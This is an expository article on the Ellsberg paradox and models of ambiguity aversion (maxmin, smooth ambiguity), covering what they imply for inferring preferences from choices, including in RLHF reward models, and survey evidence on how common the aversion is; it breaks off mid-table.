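# Inferring what people value from ambiguity-averse choices

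## What are Ellsberg choices, and why can expected utility not explain them?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds, in a pattern that no single set of probabilities explains. In the standard demonstration, which uses urns of coloured balls, many people would rather bet on an urn whose contents they know than on one whose contents they do not, whichever colour wins the prize. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made the pattern famous, and argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that this behaviour is orderly and deliberate.

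This pattern makes it hard to infer what people value from what they choose. Economists make such inferences when they estimate demand, and engineers make them when they train language models on human judgements. Most of their methods assume that people maximise expected utility, but the people in Ellsberg's examples do not.

### States, acts and probabilities

A person choosing under uncertainty does not know which of several *states* of the world is the true one. In a horse race, each possible winner is a state. An *act* is an option whose result depends on the state, such as a ticket that pays 100 if the grey horse wins and nothing otherwise. Uncertainty is called *risk* when the probabilities are known, as at a fair roulette wheel, and *ambiguity* when some of them are unknown. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) remark in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that most uncertainty outside gambling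 halls comes without objective probabilities.

The standard theory treats both kinds alike. A *prior* assigns a probability to every state, and the probabilities add up to 1. Under *subjective expected utility*, a person chooses as if she had one prior and one utility function, and took the act with the highest average utility:

value of an act = P(state 1) × U(result in state 1) + P(state 2) × U(result in state 2) + …

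The theory says "as if" because nobody supposes that people do the sum in their heads. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if she did the sum, so an observer can infer her beliefs from her bets. Ellsberg gives the example of two cricket captains who throw a die to settle who bats first. Australia bats first on an ace, and England on any other number. If Ellsberg could bet on either side to win 10 dollars, he would choose England, and an observer would rightly infer that he thinks England is more likely to bat first. The method works as long as a person's bets are consistent with one another.

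### Three colours and four bets

Ellsberg's best-known example uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion, so the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60. A person may bet on the color of a ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | unknown, from 0 to 2/3 |
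| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | unknown, from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 |

The person chooses between "red" and "black", and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The usual answers are "red" and "black or yellow", the bets with known odds. Suppose now that she has a single prior, and let *p* be her probability for black. Then:

- Preferring "red" to "black" requires 1/3 > *p*.
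- Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires 2/3 > 1 − *p*, that is, *p* > 1/3.

No number is both below and above 1/3, so expected utility cannot explain these choices. This holds whatever the size of the prize or the shape of the utility function, because every bet in the table pays either 100 or nothing, and an expected-utility maximiser who likes money takes the bet she thinks more likely to win.

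A minority make the opposite choices, "black" and "red or yellow", which are just as contradictory. Machina and Siniscalchi call these people ambiguity loving, and call those who are indifferent within both pairs ambiguity neutral. An indifferent person might also pick "red" and "black or yellow" arbitrarily, without contradicting herself. But Ellsberg reports that many people still prefer the red bet after he removes one red ball from the urn. By any even-handed estimate, they accept a slightly lower chance of winning to keep the odds known, though they switch if enough red balls are removed.

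### Two urns, and the step that fails

The other version uses two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn holds red and black balls in a proportion the chooser does not know. Within either urn, people typically do not mind which colour they bet on. But most prefer to draw from the known urn, both when red wins and when black wins. Under a single prior, these choices imply that red and black each have a chance below one half in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 1.

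Suppose a chooser's utility is linear in money and the prize is 100. She thinks the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet on either colour from the known urn is worth 50 on average. A bet on red from the unknown urn is worth between 30 and 70, and so is a bet on black, but if red is worth 30, black is worth 70. Under any single probability, at least one of the two bets on the unknown urn would be worth 50 or more, yet she prefers the known urn for both colours.

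People may still prefer the known urn after seeing a little evidence about the unknown one. Ellsberg considered a case in which people first draw a sample from the unknown urn and get one red and one black ball, or two of each. He supposed they would then pay somewhat more to bet on that urn, but still much less than they would pay to bet on the known urn. The economist Frank Knight had imagined the same comparison forty years earlier, but he predicted that someone who didn't know the proportions would have to act as though the chances were equal.

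The relevant axiom is Savage's *sure-thing principle*. It requires that if two acts pay the same amount in some state, the choice between them should not depend on what that amount is. If that state occurs, the person gets the same amount whichever act she chose, and if it does not occur, the amount is irrelevant. Changing the amount gives her no reason to change her choice in either case, so she should not change it before she knows whether the state occurs.

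In the three-colour urn, "red" and "black" both pay nothing on yellow. Raising that common payment to 100 turns them into "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Under expected utility, anyone who prefers "red" to "black" should therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The usual chooser instead prefers "red" in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, because she prefers known odds. There are exactly 60 black and yellow balls in total, so adding a win on yellow gives the black bet known odds and the red bet unknown odds.

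In the two-urn version the violation takes longer to find. Ellsberg locates it by pouring both urns into one, after marking each ball with its origin: K for the known urn, U for the unknown. The mixture holds 50 red-K balls, 50 black-K balls, and 100 U balls of unknown colours. For a person who prefers the known urn, his proof runs like this:

1. She prefers a bet on red-K to a bet on red-U.
2. Both bets lose on black-K. Let both win on it instead. By the sure-thing principle, she must prefer "red-K or black-K" to "red-U or black-K".
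3. "Red-K or black-K" wins on exactly 100 of the 200 balls. So does "red-U or black-U", and she is indifferent between these two. Put one in place of the other, and she must prefer "red-U or black-U" to "red-U or black-K".
4. Both of these bets win on red-U. Let both lose on it instead. By the sure-thing principle again, she must prefer black-U to black-K.

But she prefers black-K. An ambiguity-averse person can accept step 2, which leaves her comparing a known chance of one half with an unknown one. She can also accept the swap in step 3, since both bets offer the same known chance. She rejects step 4. The red-U and black-U balls have a known total, but once red-U stops winning, the remaining bet could win on anything from none to 100 of the balls, while the bet on black-K now wins on exactly 50. Step 3 also relies on another of Savage's axioms, which requires a complete and consistent ranking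 of acts, so someone who wants to keep the sure-thing principle could give up that axiom instead.

### Ambiguity aversion is not risk aversion

A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a bet with known odds and the same average pay-off. Expected utility can explain this preference with a utility function that rises more slowly as money increases. Suppose her utility is the square root of the money she receives. A bet that pays 100 with a known probability of one half, and nothing otherwise, then has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure 25. Her *certainty equivalent* for the bet, the sure amount she finds just as good, is therefore 25. If she also has a single prior that puts the chance of red in the unknown urn at one half, her certainty equivalent for a bet on that urn with the same pay-offs is also 25, so she is averse to risk but indifferent to ambiguity.

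The chooser with linear utility, by contrast, is averse to ambiguity but not to risk. Her certainty equivalent for the known urn is 50, the bet's average payoff, but for the unknown urn it is less than 50, whichever colour she bets on. No change to her utility function could produce that gap, because both urns offer the same two prizes. Subjective expected utility represents attitudes to risk only through the utility function and beliefs only through the prior. Ellsberg took the urns as evidence that choice also depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of a person's information about the odds. He called a situation highly ambiguous when a person has very little confidence in any one set of probabilities over other reasonable ones.

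### Choices made on purpose

Ellsberg tested whether people make these choices by mistake and would correct them if someone pointed the mistake out. He questioned people who knew the axioms well and gave them time to think again. Some, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms or said they would. The economist Jacob Marschak broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto". The decision theorist Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them, felt guilty, and went back to his analysis. A number of people reconsidered their answers in the light of the axioms and kept them, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him. Ellsberg questioned a small and unusual group informally about imaginary bets, so his results show that informed people can hold such preferences on reflection, but not how many people in general hold them.

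The choices also follow a rule. Ellsberg proposed that people score each bet by a weighted average of its expected utility at their best guess of the odds and its lowest expected utility over all the odds they consider reasonable. Suppose winning has a utility of 6 and losing 0, the best guess is one third for each colour, and the best guess gets a quarter of the weight and the worst case the rest. "Red" then scores 2 against 0.5 for "black", and "black or yellow" scores 4 against 2.5 for "red or yellow". Such a person is cautious but does not expect the worst. Someone who looked only at the worst possible pay-off would be indifferent among all four bets on the three-colour urn, since each can pay nothing. The two leading models today, maxmin expected utility and the smooth ambiguity model, also let a person consider many priors. Ellsberg did not claim to have shown that his rule is the best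 way to choose, but he did insist that people conflict with the axioms "deliberately, without apology", because it seems sensible to them.

Helzner (2026), in *From Insurance to Urns*, contrasts his reading with two others. Much of the psychological literature treats the choices as a bias, a departure from a sound standard. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that the person may have no complete ranking of the bets, so that her answers merely settle a choice between options she cannot compare. An observer inferring her values would correct for a bias but might respect a deliberate policy. If Levi is right, the ranking the observer is looking for may not exist.

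### How an algorithm learns preferences from choices

Ellsberg recognized that if people choose as he described, an observer cannot derive their probabilities or utilities from bets on the ambiguous events. A *preference learner* is an algorithm that tries to derive utilities from choices. It assumes a rule by which utilities lead to choices, then searches for the utilities that would make the recorded choices most probable.

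People are not perfectly consistent, so the assumed rule has to leave room for error. The usual one is the *logit rule*, which AI researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. In the form given by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). With two options A and B this becomes:

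P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (EU(A) − EU(B))))

EU stands for expected utility, and β measures how closely a person's choices track it. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she chooses the option with higher EU more reliably. Suppose her utility is linear and she chooses between a known 50% chance of 100, worth 50 to her, and a sure 30. She takes the bet about 73% of the time if β is 0.05 and about 88% of the time if β is 0.1.

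A learner can use the formula in reverse to infer utilities from choices. Suppose someone chooses ten times between the same known bet and a sure 40, and takes the sure 40 eight times. Fix the utility of nothing at 0, the utility of 100 at 100, and β at 0.1. If her utility were linear, she would take the sure 40 only 27% of the time, so eight out of ten would be very improbable. Her choices are most probable when the formula gives 80%, which happens when the utility of 40 is about 64. The learner concludes that she is risk-averse, because her utility for 40 is more than halfway from her utility for nothing to her utility for 100. We had to fix the ends of the scale because the formula contains only differences in utility, so adding the same amount to every utility changes no prediction.

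*Inverse reinforcement learning* extends this to sequences of decisions. The observer watches an expert act step by step and infers the reward function she is trying to maximise. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, contains a compact version in which the expert follows the logit rule at each step, with the total reward she can expect after each action replacing expected utility. The observer multiplies the probabilities of her successive actions to get the probability of the whole sequence under each candidate reward function, then uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards the candidates that make the observed sequence more probable.

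*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) mentions two groups who use these methods. Marketing analysts study coupon redemptions to predict how customers will respond to a new offer, and engineers extract a reward function from expert drivers so that a vehicle can reproduce their behaviour. Economists derived the same choice formula from a different assumption, that each option has a random extra value that the chooser sees but the analyst does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that designers of recommender systems often assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

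The most prominent current use is in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers fit a reward model to these comparisons with the logit formula, called the Bradley-Terry-Luce model in this setting, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), developers in practice treat β as a fixed constant, which amounts to assuming that people depart from their true preferences by uniform random noise rather than systematically.

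Random noise of this sort cannot produce the systematic pattern of Ellsberg choices. In the three-colour urn, if a person assigns probability *p* to black and the utility of nothing is 0, the expected utility of "red" minus that of "black" is (1/3 − *p*) times the utility of the prize. The expected utility of "black or yellow" minus that of "red or yellow" is (*p* − 1/3) times the same utility. Each difference is the negative of the other, so under the logit rule the probabilities of choosing "red" and "black or yellow" add up to 1. If 70% of a group take "red", then 30% should take "black or yellow", even if members of the group differ in their priors and utilities. No value of β can therefore produce a majority for both.

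## How do the two leading models explain these choices?

Under expected utility, a person has one prior. In the two leading models of ambiguity aversion she has several, and the models differ in how she combines them. In *maxmin expected utility*, she values an option by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors. In the *smooth ambiguity model*, she weights the priors and averages the option's expected utilities under them, counting low values more heavily than high ones. Either model can account for Ellsberg's choices. They make different predictions about other choices, such as how she spreads money over several unknown urns, and they differ in how much an observer can learn from her choices.

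### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published the maxmin rule in 1989. A person has a set of priors, which they call *C*, and ranks acts like this:

value of an act = the lowest expected utility that any prior in *C* gives it

The chooser with the two urns allows the chance of red in the unknown urn to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. For a bet on red, the worst of these is 0.3, so the bet is worth 30. For a bet on black, the worst is 0.7, which leaves black a chance of 0.3, so that bet is also worth 30. A bet on the known urn is worth 50 because its expected utility is 50 under every prior. She can prefer the known urn for both colours without contradicting herself because she uses a different prior for each bet.

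Machina and Siniscalchi apply the rule to the three-colour urn. If the person allows every possible number of black balls and the prize is 100, "red" is worth 33.3, "black" 0, "red or yellow" 33.3 and "black or yellow" 66.7. These values imply the usual choices, but "red or yellow" is oddly worth no more than "red", even though it also wins on yellow. The tie disappears if her set of probabilities is narrower. If she thinks the chance of black lies between 2/9 and 4/9, "black" is worth 22.2 and "red or yellow" 55.6, and she still makes the usual choices.

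### The axioms behind the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler asked what conditions a person's choices must satisfy for this rule to describe them. In their framework, an act assigns each state a lottery with known odds, so two acts can be *mixed*. An even mixture of a bet on red and a bet on black gives the person equal chances of receiving what the first bet pays and what the second pays, whichever ball is drawn.

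Four of their axioms also hold under expected utility. The person can rank all acts, and her ranking is transitive. The ranking has no sudden jumps. If she finds the outcome of one act at least as good as the outcome of another in every state, she finds the first act at least as good overall. She is not indifferent among all acts.

Expected utility adds *independence*, which requires her ranking of two acts to stay the same when she mixes each with the same third act in the same proportion. The chooser with the two urns breaks this axiom. She is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn, but not after she mixes each bet evenly with a bet on black. The black mixture is still a bet on black, worth 30, while the red mixture is worth 50 because it gives an even chance of 100 whichever ball comes out.

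Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker axioms:

- *Uncertainty aversion*: if she is indifferent between two acts, she finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.
- *Certainty-independence*: her ranking of two acts survives mixing when the third act is constant, that is, when it pays the same in every state.

Uncertainty aversion describes a taste for hedging. A bet on red wins when a bet on black loses, so a mixture of the two depends less on what is in the urn. Under certainty-independence, mixing two acts with the same constant act doesn't change a person's preference between them, because a constant act cannot offset anything.

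Under certainty-independence, if both pay-offs of the bet on red rise by 20, to 120 on red and 20 on black, the bet's value also rises by 20, from 30 to 50. If both pay-offs double instead, its value doubles to 60. The chooser therefore gives up a fifth of the prize to avoid the unknown urn, whether the prize is 1 or 1,000 and however well off she is. This is a strong restriction, and Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, cites experiments in which people depart from even a weaker form of it.

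### What the theorem makes unique

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies the axioms exactly when some utility function and some set of priors make her a maxmin chooser. As under expected utility, her utility function is unique up to scale and origin, so multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant changes no prediction. The set of priors is also unique, provided that it is closed and convex. A convex set contains every average of its members. Uniqueness requires convexity because someone who considered only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 would make the same choices as someone who also considered everything in between, since the lowest expected utility always lies at one end of the range.

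In the two-colour case an observer needs only two prices to find the set. The chooser values a bet on red at 30, so her lowest chance of red is 0.3. She also values a bet on black at 30, so her lowest chance of black is 0.3, which makes her highest chance of red 0.7. With more states the observer needs more bets, but prices still identify the set. If two closed and convex sets differ, some act has a lower minimum expected utility under one than under the other, and the chooser's price for that act shows which set is hers.

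This set need not match the range of odds she considers possible. Someone who follows Ellsberg's rule, for example, values a bet at a weighted average of its value under her best guess and its value in the worst case. If her best guess for red is 0.5, she considers anything from 0.1 to 0.9 reasonable, and she gives each part half the weight, she values a bet on either color at 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30. On this urn she chooses exactly like the maxmin chooser with the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Machina and Siniscalchi show that Ellsberg's rule is always equivalent to maxmin with a set that is narrower in this way. An observer who finds the range 0.3 to 0.7 therefore can't tell how much of it comes from what the person knows and how much from her caution. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, made this their main complaint against maxmin.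 Someone's set of priors may grow because she has less information or because she has become more averse to ambiguity.

### Relatives of maxmin

Under the *α-maxmin* rule, a person considers the best case as well as the worst, valuing an act at α times its lowest expected utility plus 1 − α times its highest. Suppose her α is 0.7 and she thinks every composition of the unknown urn is possible. A bet on red is then worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30. Maxmin gives all bets on the urn the same values as α-maxmin does here if the probability of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. An observer therefore cannot distinguish a complete pessimist with a narrow range from a partial pessimist with a wide one. Machina and Siniscalchi find the same problem in the three-colour urn, and warn against reading α as a measure of ambiguity aversion.

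*Choquet expected utility*, which Schmeidler also published in 1989, replaces the prior with weights that need not sum to 1. Red and black might each have a weight of 0.3, while "red or black" has a weight of 1. To value a bet, the person takes the worse pay-off in full and adds the possible gain above it, multiplied by the weight of the event that brings the gain. A ticket that pays 100 on red and 40 on black is worth 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58, which is also its maxmin value. Every Choquet chooser who satisfies uncertainty aversion is also a maxmin chooser, but some maxmin choosers have sets of priors that no such weights can reproduce.

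Maxmin treats all priors in the set equally and ignores those outside it. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains, *variational preferences* allow intermediate cases by attaching a penalty to each prior. The person adds the penalty to the act's expected utility under that prior and takes the lowest total across priors, so an implausible prior matters only when the act's expected utility under it is very low. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside.

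### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2005, let the person consider some priors more plausible than others:

value of an act = μ(prior 1) × φ(expected utility under prior 1) + μ(prior 2) × φ(expected utility under prior 2) + …

The person works out the act's expected utility under each prior, using her utility function *u*, which represents her attitude to risk. The weights μ represent how likely she thinks each prior is to be right, and they add up to 1. The function φ is increasing, and its shape represents her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she averages the priors into one and maximises expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it rises more and more slowly, a loss of expected utility under one prior matters more to her than an equal gain under another, so she dislikes acts whose expected utility depends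 on which prior is right.

Suppose that the chooser gives equal weight to two priors, a 0.3 chance of red and a 0.7 chance of red, and that φ(x) = −exp(−0.05x). A bet on red has an expected utility of 30 under the first prior and 70 under the second.

1. φ(30) is −0.223 and φ(70) is −0.030, so their average is −0.127.
2. The sure amount with the same φ is 41.3, because −exp(−0.05 × 41.3) is also −0.127.

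Her certainty equivalent is therefore about 41.3 for red and, by symmetry, for black. The bet on the known urn has an expected utility of 50 under both priors, so she values it at 50 and prefers it to a bet on either colour from the unknown urn.

A larger number in place of 0.05 makes φ more concave. Her value for the bet then falls towards the maxmin value of 30:

| φ(x) = −exp(−kx), with k = | Certainty equivalent of a bet on red |
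|---|---|
| 0 (φ a straight line) | 50.0 |
| 0.01 | 48.0 |
| 0.05 | 41.3 |
| 0.1 | 36.7 |
| 0.2 | 33.5 |
| 0.5 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 30.7 |

For large k the value is close to 30 + 0.69/k, because the term for the bad prior is much larger than the other. Klibanoff and colleagues proved the general result that, as ambiguity aversion grows without limit, a smooth chooser's ranking of acts approaches that of a maxmin chooser whose set contains the same priors. The size of k is meaningful only relative to the unit of utility. Here winning is worth 100; if it were worth 1, the same person would have a k of 5 instead of 0.05.

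Unlike under maxmin, the weights also matter. If the chooser gives three quarters of the weight to a 0.7 chance of red and the rest to a 0.3 chance, she values red at about 50.9 and black at about 34.9. A maxmin chooser who considers the same two priors values both at 30. If she instead spreads her weight evenly over the range from 0.3 to 0.7, she values either colour at about 46.8, because most of the priors are then close to 0.5.

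To derive the formula, Klibanoff and colleagues also consider bets on which prior is right, such as a bet that the urn holds 30 red balls. They call these *second-order acts*. They assume that the person maximises expected utility both over lotteries with known odds and over second-order acts, but perhaps with a different utility function for each. A third axiom connects the two by requiring her to treat a bet on red as if it paid the bet's certainty equivalent under whichever prior turns out to be right, which is 30 if the chance of red is 0.3 and 70 if it is 0.7. Ambiguity aversion then means that she is more averse to risk about which prior is right than to risk in a lottery. In their example, a manager hears different chances of success from different experts. She may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but trust that figure less than a 20% chance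 in a lottery and act more cautiously on it.

With an exponential φ, the person's ambiguity aversion is constant, so adding the same utility in every state never changes how she ranks two acts. With other shapes of φ, the ranking can change. Klibanoff and colleagues give an example with φ(x) = ln(x) and utility linear in money. One bet pays 1 with a known chance of 0.18. Another pays 1 with a chance that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The person prefers the known chance, even though the unknown one averages 0.2. Now let both bets also pay 100 on a separate event with a known probability of one half. She switches to the unknown chance, because ln(x) is much less curved near 50 than near 0. A maxmin chooser never switches, because the extra payment adds the same amount to both bets and she still compares 0.18 with 0.1.

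### Kinked and smooth indifference curves

The models differ most clearly when a person can choose how much ambiguity to bear. Suppose she has 100 to spend on tickets. A red ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. A black ticket costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the ball is black. A pair with one ticket of each colour costs 1 and pays 1 for certain, so she can avoid the ambiguity by buying 100 of each.

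| Chooser | Red tickets | Black tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a prior of 0.5 | 222 | 0 |
| Maxmin, with chances of red from 0.3 to 0.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Smooth, with equal weight on 0.3 and 0.7 and k = 0.05 | about 114 | about 89 |

The maxmin chooser buys equal numbers of red and black tickets at any price of red between 0.3 and 0.7. If she held more red than black, she would value her tickets as though the chance of red were 0.3, and would find red too expensive. If she held more black, she would use 0.7 and find black too expensive. An *indifference curve* joins the combinations of tickets that a person finds equally good. The maxmin chooser's curves have a kink where the numbers of red and black are equal, because the prior she uses jumps between 0.3 and 0.7 there. The smooth chooser's curves have no kink. When her holdings are nearly equal, her expected utility is almost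 the same under every prior, so she behaves much like an expected-utility maximiser with the average prior of 0.5. She therefore buys exactly equal numbers only when the prices are equal.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main models of ambiguity aversion by whether they lead to a kinked or a smooth form. Maxmin, α-maxmin and Choquet expected utility lead to the kinked form, in which people choose unambiguous holdings over a range of prices. In the smooth form, they almost never choose such holdings. In principle, an experimenter can tell the two forms apart by varying the prices.

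For the same reason, the models disagree about small bets. If the prize is 10 instead of 100, the maxmin chooser values a bet on red at 3, while the smooth chooser with k = 0.05 values it at 4.9, almost as much as the known bet at 5. Epstein (2010) argues in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* that aversion to small amounts of ambiguity helps explain behaviour in asset markets that is puzzling under smooth models. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that kinks may be important but are a separate phenomenon, since people can have kinked preferences without making Ellsberg's choices.

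Epstein also pointed out that the models differ when there are two unknown urns. Suppose two people who have never been in contact fill one urn each, and the chance of red in either urn may be 0.3 or 0.7. The chooser can bet on red from either urn or take an even mixture of the two bets. Under maxmin the mixture is worth 30, the same as either bet, because the chance of red could be 0.3 in both urns. In the smooth model with equal weights and k = 0.05, the mixture is worth about 45.2, compared with 41.3 for a single urn, because the chance of red is 0.3 in both urns only a quarter of the time.

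Epstein finds the maxmin answer natural because the urns are unrelated, so one bet does not hedge the other. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that an ambiguity-averse person should want to diversify across independent unknowns, as a risk-averse investor diversifies across independent risks. They also cite an experiment in which ambiguity-averse people tended to prefer the mixture. Their comparison with the investor seems right for people who think some priors more plausible than others. It does not apply to someone who cannot say how likely it is that both urns are bad, and maxmin describes her better.

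### Does the smooth model separate beliefs from attitudes?

Klibanoff and colleagues say the chief advantage of their model is that μ describes what a person knows and φ describes her taste. If they are right, an observer could measure her φ from choices about urns and use it to predict how she will invest, since her taste is the same even though her information is different. Several economists had already used the model this way, taking a plausible φ from choices about urns and putting it into models of the stock market. Epstein argued that this was unjustified.

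His argument uses two linked urns. The first contains balls labelled r, b or g. A third are labelled r, and the split between b and g is unknown. Someone draws a ball from this urn, and its label determines which three balls go into the second urn. The label r means one red, one blue and one green; b means one red and two blue; g means one red and two green. People can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from the second urn or on the label of the ball drawn from the first.

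An ambiguity-averse person should make Ellsberg's choices about the labels as well as the colours. If anything, she should be more cautious about the labels, because she knows less about them. The chance of a blue ball is at least 1/9, but the chance of the label b could be zero. But a bet on the label is a bet on the composition of the second urn, which Epstein's analysis treats as a second-order act. Klibanoff and colleagues assume that people maximise expected utility over second-order acts, so on this analysis their model would rule out Ellsberg's choices about the labels.

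Epstein next compares two scenarios. In both, the first urn has 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r. In the second scenario the person also learns that at least 20 balls are labelled b and at least 20 are labelled g. She now knows more about the urn, so she should pay more for a bet on blue. But she still has no reason to think b more likely than g, so by symmetry μ gives each label a weight of one third in both scenarios. If φ is her taste and stays the same, the model gives the bet on blue the same value in both. The value can rise only if φ changes, even though only her information has changed.

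Klibanoff and colleagues answer that Epstein's description of the states leaves out what the person has learned. She is uncertain about the contents of the first urn, so a prior should describe those contents and not just the result of one draw. They work with a first urn of six balls, two of them labelled r. The other four may include four, three, two, one or no balls with the label b, which makes five possible compositions, and μ is her belief about these five. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out two of them. With equal weight on the remaining compositions, a prize of 100 and k = 0.05, the model gives these values:

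| Bet | Before she learns this | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Blue ball | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| Label b | 21.1 | 28.9 |

These are the preferences that Epstein considered natural, including the greater caution about labels. Only μ has changed, because the person's information has changed, and φ is the same throughout.

Epstein had foreseen this kind of answer and objected that if an analyst can always add states, no choice could refute the assumption about second-order acts, especially when the first urn exists only in the person's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that experimenters can test the assumption with physical urns, and that the analyst should list the states before seeing any choices, by asking what information the person has.

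The two sides also disagree about what happens when the odds become known. Suppose the chooser learns that a fair coin decided whether the unknown urn would hold 30 or 70 red balls, so the chance of red is exactly one half. Epstein argues that the chooser's μ already gave the two compositions equal weight, so in the model she would still value the bet at 41.3, which would be a mistake in handling known probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues hold that she no longer faces any ambiguity, so she puts all her weight on a single prior of 0.5 and values the bet at 50.

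The reply removes the contradiction, but an observer still has to find μ and φ, and cannot infer both from the price of a single bet. For example, a person with k = 0.05 who gives equal weight to 0.3 and 0.7 values red at 41.3, and so does a person with k = 0.17 who spreads her weight evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Klibanoff and colleagues identify μ and φ from bets on which prior is right, but they concede, as Machina and Siniscalchi note, that observers may not always be able to see such choices.

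Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, showed that choices among ordinary acts can suffice when the priors are *identifiable*, meaning that the person expects the full description of the state to reveal which prior was right. An urn that people can open afterwards meets this condition if each state records both the colour of the ball and the contents of the urn. The observer then looks for events that satisfy the sure-thing principle. In the smooth model, "the urn holds 30 red balls" satisfies it because what the person would receive if the urn held something else does not affect how she ranks acts that differ only when it holds 30. "The ball is red" does not satisfy it, because what she would receive if the ball were black can hedge a bet on red. The events that satisfy the principle are the ones that would resolve the ambiguity she perceives.

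Under Denti and Pomatto's main axiom, if she prefers one act to another given every event that passes the test, then hedging by mixing both acts with a third must never reverse her preference. From this and five more standard axioms, they derive the smooth formula, with *u* and φ unique up to scale and origin. The formula's μ is also unique unless she is neutral to ambiguity, in which case her choices reveal only her average prior.

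Their result restores the separation when no single prior has positive weight. This excludes a chooser who puts half her weight on 0.3 and half on 0.7. Ozbek extends the approach to finitely many states, provided that they fall into at least three groups, one for each prior. Ozbek also drops the assumption that μ and φ stay fixed as a person becomes better off, and gives separate tests for a change in each. If φ changes, an observer who measures it with small prizes cannot assume that it also applies to large ones, even if the observer knows the person's beliefs exactly.

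## How common and how stable is ambiguity aversion?

Experimenters have repeated Ellsberg's bets many times and, according to Machina and Siniscalchi, have confirmed the typical choices. The average aversion is mild, though, and people differ widely. A sizeable minority prefer unknown odds, and many people prefer known odds for some bets and unknown odds for others.

### How many people are averse?

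Laboratory estimates of how common ambiguity aversion is differ. *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2014) reports that when Yoram Halevy asked people to price bets on four urns, only about 20% behaved as if they were neutral to ambiguity. In their own experiment, Ahn and colleagues could not reject expected utility for 64.3% of subjects, and they classified 10.4% as ambiguity-averse and 2.6% as ambiguity-seeking. *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* describes experiments in which people chose which events to bet on, and a large majority were neutral to ambiguity while few were averse.

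Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers treated mistakes. Halevy classified people by how they ranked the urns. This tends to overstate departures from neutrality, because a neutral person who carelessly priced one urn at 48 and another at 50 could look averse. Ahn and colleagues called a person averse only if a statistical test ruled out neutrality, which tends to understate such departures because an averse person who chose erratically could pass as neutral.

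Measured ambiguity aversion also depends on how experimenters pay people. They often pay for one question picked at random, which lets a careful subject hedge. Suppose she bets on red from the unknown urn in one question and on black from the same urn in another, and a coin toss decides which question counts. Her chance of winning is then one half, whatever the urn holds. She can therefore choose the unknown urn both times and look neutral, even though she dislikes unknown odds. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment in which this payment method roughly halved the measured aversion.

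Students in a laboratory may also differ from everyone else. For *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes* (2022), von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann studied 2,177 members of a representative Dutch panel, all of whom managed their household's finances. They answered up to six rounds of questions between November 2018 and May 2021. In each question they chose between a bet on the Amsterdam stock index and a spin of a wheel with a known chance of winning, either of which could pay €20. One bet, for example, paid if €1,000 invested in the index was worth more than €1,100 six months later. After each answer the researchers adjusted the wheel's chance of winning, to approximate the chance at which the person considered the wheel as good as the bet (the person's matching probability).

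They asked about three events and the opposite of each. For a person who is neutral to ambiguity, the matching probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The average answers added up to less:

| Value of €1,000 after six months | Event | Opposite | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than €1,100 | 35% | 51% | 86% |
| Less than €950 | 37% | 55% | 92% |
| Between €950 and €1,100 | 56% | 42% | 98% |

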